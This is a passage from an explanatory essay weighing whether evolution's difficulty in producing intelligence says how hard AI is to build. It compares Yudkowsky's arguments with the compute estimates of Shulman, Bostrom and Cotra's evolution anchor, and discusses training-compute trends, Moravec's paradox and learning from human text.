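Shulman and Bostrom find two arguments here. One is that a problem solved by a blind process can't be extremely hard, so engineers will solve it somehow. This assumes that engineers are good at finding clever solutions, which needs evidence from outside evolution. Someone with enough faith in engineers doesn't need evolution's example, because they would expect engineers to solve even problems that evolution had failed to solve. The other is that engineers could rerun evolution on a fast enough computer. That depends on how much computing it would take, which we can try to estimate.

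### Wheels and bacteria

Yudkowsky claims more specifically that how hard intelligence was for evolution sets an upper limit on how hard it is for engineers. At any stage on the way to intelligence, further progress should take engineers no more effort than it took natural selection.

His example is the freely rotating wheel. Wheels are very efficient, but evolution has produced them only a few times, such as in ATP synthase, a molecule with a spinning part that helps cells store energy. No animal moves on wheels, because half a wheel is no use to an animal and so selection has no series of small improvements to follow. An engineer can picture the whole wheel, imagine what might go wrong and change the design before building anything.

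Yudkowsky expects to find many places where natural selection gets stuck and foresight doesn't, and few where the reverse is true. One good reason to agree with him is that engineers can use evolution's method whenever their own fails. Chemists already improve enzymes by making random mutations and keeping the best variants. Given the same time and materials, engineers should do at least as well as evolution.

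Engineers don't have the same time and materials as evolution. Yudkowsky cites an estimate that between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> organisms lived before humans appeared. He even claims that if natural selection needed 10<sup>100</sup> tries to solve a problem, the problem still couldn't be very hard in an absolute sense, because evolution is so stupid. This goes too far, because foresight helps only when a problem has a structure that somebody can understand. Someone guessing blindly would open a lock with a hundred-digit code in about 10<sup>100</sup> tries, and a genius who knew nothing about the code couldn't do any better.

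Self-replication is an awkward case for Yudkowsky. The bacterium *E. coli* can copy itself in about an hour, given only sugar and a few simple salts. Engineers have never built a machine that makes a complete copy of itself from raw materials, as Yudkowsky concedes in a footnote. Some 3D printers can print many of their own plastic parts, but people must supply the motors and chips. Yudkowsky adds that complex cells and many-celled bodies each took evolution about a billion years, while engineers have had no comparable trouble making complicated things out of complicated parts.

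The bacterium doesn't refute his claim, because he also says that evolution has a long head start. Engineers have had less than a century to work on self-replication and not much reason to try, since a car factory doesn't need to build other car factories. But the head start makes the claim hard to test, because whenever engineers fail to match something in nature, a defender can say that they need more time. So the claim is little help with dates, which are what the difficulty reading is about.

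Engineers also tend to reach the same result by a different route. Some bacteria turn nitrogen from the air into a form that plants can use at the temperature of the soil. Fertiliser factories do this at over 400 degrees Celsius and more than a hundred times atmospheric pressure. Chemists made fertiliser without ever matching the bacteria at their own method, and engineers could likewise reach intelligence by a different route from evolution's.

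### The price of rerunning evolution

In 2012, Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate how much computing it would take to rerun the evolution of intelligence. They left out most of what evolution did, since a computer runs on electricity and doesn't need to reinvent the chemistry that powers cells. They counted only nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old.

About 10<sup>19</sup> insects are alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, that makes 10<sup>24</sup> neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied this by ten to cover all other animals. Simulating one neuron takes anywhere from about one operation per second to about ten billion, depending on how much detail we want. They concluded that to get through a billion years of evolution in one year, a computer would have to perform between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations per second.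 (The figures they list seem to give about 10<sup>34</sup> at the lower end, but this hardly matters in a range so wide.)

The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10<sup>16</sup>. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, so another century at that rate would have added about fifteen zeros and reached only the bottom of the range.

This estimate is for copying evolution without improving on it. An engineer could select for intelligence alone, using a series of gradually harder tests. Evolution also selected for many other things, such as success in the contest between parasites and immune systems, and it kept producing mutations that had always been fatal. Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether such improvements would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). That uncertainty is so large that we can't tell from their estimate whether the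 project is hopeless or easy.

A later, better-known estimate came from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, who wanted to forecast when AI would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that she treated computing as the main bottleneck. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) compared the computing needed to train such an AI with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. She gave most weight to estimates for a neural network that does about as much computing per second as a human brain, or somewhat more.

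The evolution anchor required the most computation. According to CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, Cotra assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> of our ancestors were alive at any time, and that the average one did as much computing as a nematode, a tiny worm. At 10,000 operations per second each, this comes to 10<sup>25</sup> operations per second. Over 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years, the total is 10<sup>41</sup> operations.

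*Revisiting the evolution anchor in the biological anchors* estimates the same quantity from energy and gets slightly lower upper limits. The table lists these figures with some others, all converted to total operations.

| What the computing is for | Total operations |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020 | 10<sup>23</sup> |
| One human brain for 30 years, at Cotra's central estimate | 10<sup>24</sup> |
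| Training the largest version of Llama 3.1 (2024) | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Cotra's neural network estimates | 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>38</sup> |
| Evolution, upper limits from energy use | 2 × 10<sup>40</sup> to 6 × 10<sup>40</sup> |
| Evolution, Cotra | 10<sup>41</sup> |
| Evolution, Shulman and Bostrom | 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> |

Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that Cotra's figure includes the computation for animals' neurons but not for their environment. The error could be many orders of magnitude. If simulating each worm's surroundings took a million operations per second, the total would be about a hundred times higher. Shulman and Bostrom had considered this problem and thought that a simple artificial world, built to reward reasoning, might work better than a copy of nature. They agreed that a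 simulation accurate down to the smallest physical details would take an infeasible amount of computation. Using robots in the real world wouldn't solve the problem either, because they might need millions of years to repeat the important steps.

*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* reports that Cotra also adjusted her biological figures by factors of roughly 10 to 1,000, because living systems are generally more efficient than man-made ones. A machine may therefore need more computing than the animal it imitates. This doesn't contradict Yudkowsky, who was writing about how hard it is to find a design, not how efficiently the design runs.

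### What engineers have spent so far

Companies seldom say how much computing their newest models took to train. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, reports that the amount of computing available has been growing about 3.6-fold a year. If training runs have kept growing at that rate since Llama 3.1, a comparable run in autumn 2026 would take about 7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That is several hundred times what a brain does in thirty years, but less than a hundred-trillionth of Cotra's figure for evolution.

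The retrospective also examines why Cotra's forecast, which centred on the 2050s, now looks too late to many people. She was close on how quickly spending would rise and computing would get cheaper, but she expected training methods to become about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the actual gain was about 200 per cent. Effective computing, which counts both the added computing and the better methods, grew 10.7-fold a year, while she had expected about 3.6-fold.

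If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from GPT-3's level, it would pass even the evolution anchor in the late 2030s. This projection is unreliable, because spending can't keep rising that fast for long and better ways to train language models don't reduce the compute needed to simulate worms. But it shows how quickly a barrier that seemed likely to hold for a century can start to look uncertain.

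Engineers have got this far with language models by using gradient descent rather than rerunning evolution. After each batch of examples, the computer works out how a small change to each of the model's billions of parameters would affect its errors, and adjusts them all at once. Natural selection works more slowly, because a change has to occur in a living animal and affect how many of its offspring survive. Programs that copy mutation and selection have designed good radio antennas, but in 2013 Yudkowsky thought they were using far too little computing to produce anything like a spider's brain.

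Gradient descent is probably the best evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that engineers can get past obstacles that stop evolution. It also makes the evolution anchor much less relevant. The anchor is a rough estimate of how much computing would be enough if every better method failed, and it holds only if Earth wasn't extraordinarily lucky.

### The ladder from lizard to human

In 2013, Yudkowsky thought that people misjudged AI's progress because they used the wrong scale. Their scale ran from the village idiot to Einstein, and AI seemed stuck below the bottom of it. His ran from a rock through a bacterium, a spider, a lizard, a mouse and a chimpanzee to a human, and on this scale AI was moving slowly but steadily. He saw no sign that progress toward mouse-level intelligence had stalled.

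He also inferred from the ladder what a serious obstacle would look like. Researchers might build AI as clever as a lizard and, twenty years later, still be unable to build AI as clever as a mouse. Once they reached mouse level, he thought, getting to human level might be easy, since natural selection seems to have got from mice to humans without much trouble.

AI has not gained abilities in the order that evolution produced them. Language models can now write software and prove mathematical theorems, which no animal except humans has done. But no robot can live as a mouse does, finding food in an unfamiliar building, squeezing through gaps and escaping from cats.

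METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. For GPT-4, from 2023, this was about three and a half minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives a figure of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR's current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Models still fail half the time on tasks of these lengths, and most of the tasks involve software, so the figures show rapid progress in one kind of work and can't be compared with a mouse's abilities.

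The contrast between walking and chess that Goldfeder and colleagues describe is known as Moravec's paradox. They also mention a test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine has to walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Cotra noted in 2020 that repetitive but delicate factory work, such as tying knots, had been hard to automate because of tiny variations.

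Some of this gap comes from robots' bodies. A robot has fewer sensors than a mouse, heavy motors and a battery that runs down, so it might move clumsily even with a clever program. But people can use remote control to make robots do many jobs that the robots can't do by themselves, so the body is not the only problem.

### What the order does to the argument

Moravec's explanation was that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine seeing and moving, but very little time to refine abstract thought. A machine can therefore beat us more easily at algebra than at walking.

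"Hard for evolution" can mean that something took a long time or that few lineages ever managed it. Sight and movement took a very long time to perfect, but they are common. Language and mathematics appeared in only one lineage, but quickly once our ancestors had the necessary abilities. Engineers have had more trouble with sight and movement than with language and mathematics, so in this case time has been a better guide to what engineers find hard than rarity, which the difficulty reading relies on.

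We shouldn't rely too heavily on a single comparison, especially as AI systems still fail at some things most people can do. But critics can no longer argue that, because only one species has language and abstract reasoning, machines must be far from having them.

The order in which AI has gained abilities is awkward for Yudkowsky too. He considered a future in which engineers take eighty years to build an AI at the level of *Homo erectus*, then another ninety to reach ours. He wrote that this would astonish him, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain structure, so anyone who could build a chimpanzee's intelligence should be able to add what humans have. Engineers have since built many of the distinctively human abilities without first building the ones we share with chimpanzees. He had not considered this likely, though two footnotes allow for it. In one, he says that AI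 might match *Homo erectus* at most tasks without resembling it, as chess programs match us at chess. In the other, he imagines AI that is far ahead of lizards in some respects but still lacks something vital that mice have.

His prediction about obstacles is also much less useful. If AI never passes through a stage where its overall abilities resemble a lizard's, nobody can check whether it is stuck there. The abilities a system lacks might be minor, or they might be what keeps it from working for months without help. We can't use the ladder to tell which, because it is based on the assumption that abilities arrive together, as they do in animals.

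### Learning from human text

Critics can fairly reply that language models learned from text that people wrote, so they began with much of what evolution and culture had already produced. Their success therefore doesn't show that intelligence is easy to create from scratch.

These systems learn from human-produced material at almost every stage. Cotra described in 2020 how a company might automate its customer service calls. It would train a model on a huge amount of text from the internet, then on transcripts of calls handled by human staff, and then improve it using ratings from customers or supervisors. The model would never have to invent a language or discover for itself what an apology is for.

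So we can't take the difference between 10<sup>27</sup> and 10<sup>41</sup> operations as a measure of how much better engineers are than evolution, because engineers used the results of evolution's work without having to repeat it. We can learn rather little from their success about how hard it would be to produce general intelligence on a planet with no intelligent beings to learn from.

This hardly helps the critics with forecasting, though, because engineers do have the text. Predicting when they will build something requires knowing how hard it is for them with everything they can use. Yudkowsky made a similar point about mice. If building a mouse's mind from scratch turned out to be mysteriously hard, researchers could still study real mice and copy them. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn, replying to Chalmers, feared that AI would leave out culture, which he thought crucial to human intelligence.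 Chalmers answered that engineers could simply build it in. Training on text builds in a large part of it.

The reply matters more when we ask how far machines can surpass us. Text records what people have thought, so it contains no examples of abilities that no human has. If learning from people is the only efficient method, progress might slow once models have learned what we know.

But some systems have gone beyond human ability without human examples. AlphaZero became better than any person at chess and Go by playing against itself. Developers now also train language models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, so the models can find solutions that nobody showed them. In both cases, the computer can tell quickly and at little expense whether an attempt has succeeded. A model that learned to start a company or run a hospital only from its own attempts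 would need years to find out whether it had done well.

The role of text also suggests a different explanation for the order in which machines gained abilities. People have written down many proofs and programs, but hardly anything about how firmly to grip an egg. Machines may lag behind mice at physical skills because they lack this data, rather than because evolution spent so long on those skills. If so, robots should improve quickly once companies have recorded enough examples of people and robots handling things. If Moravec is right, physical skill will stay difficult even with plenty of data.
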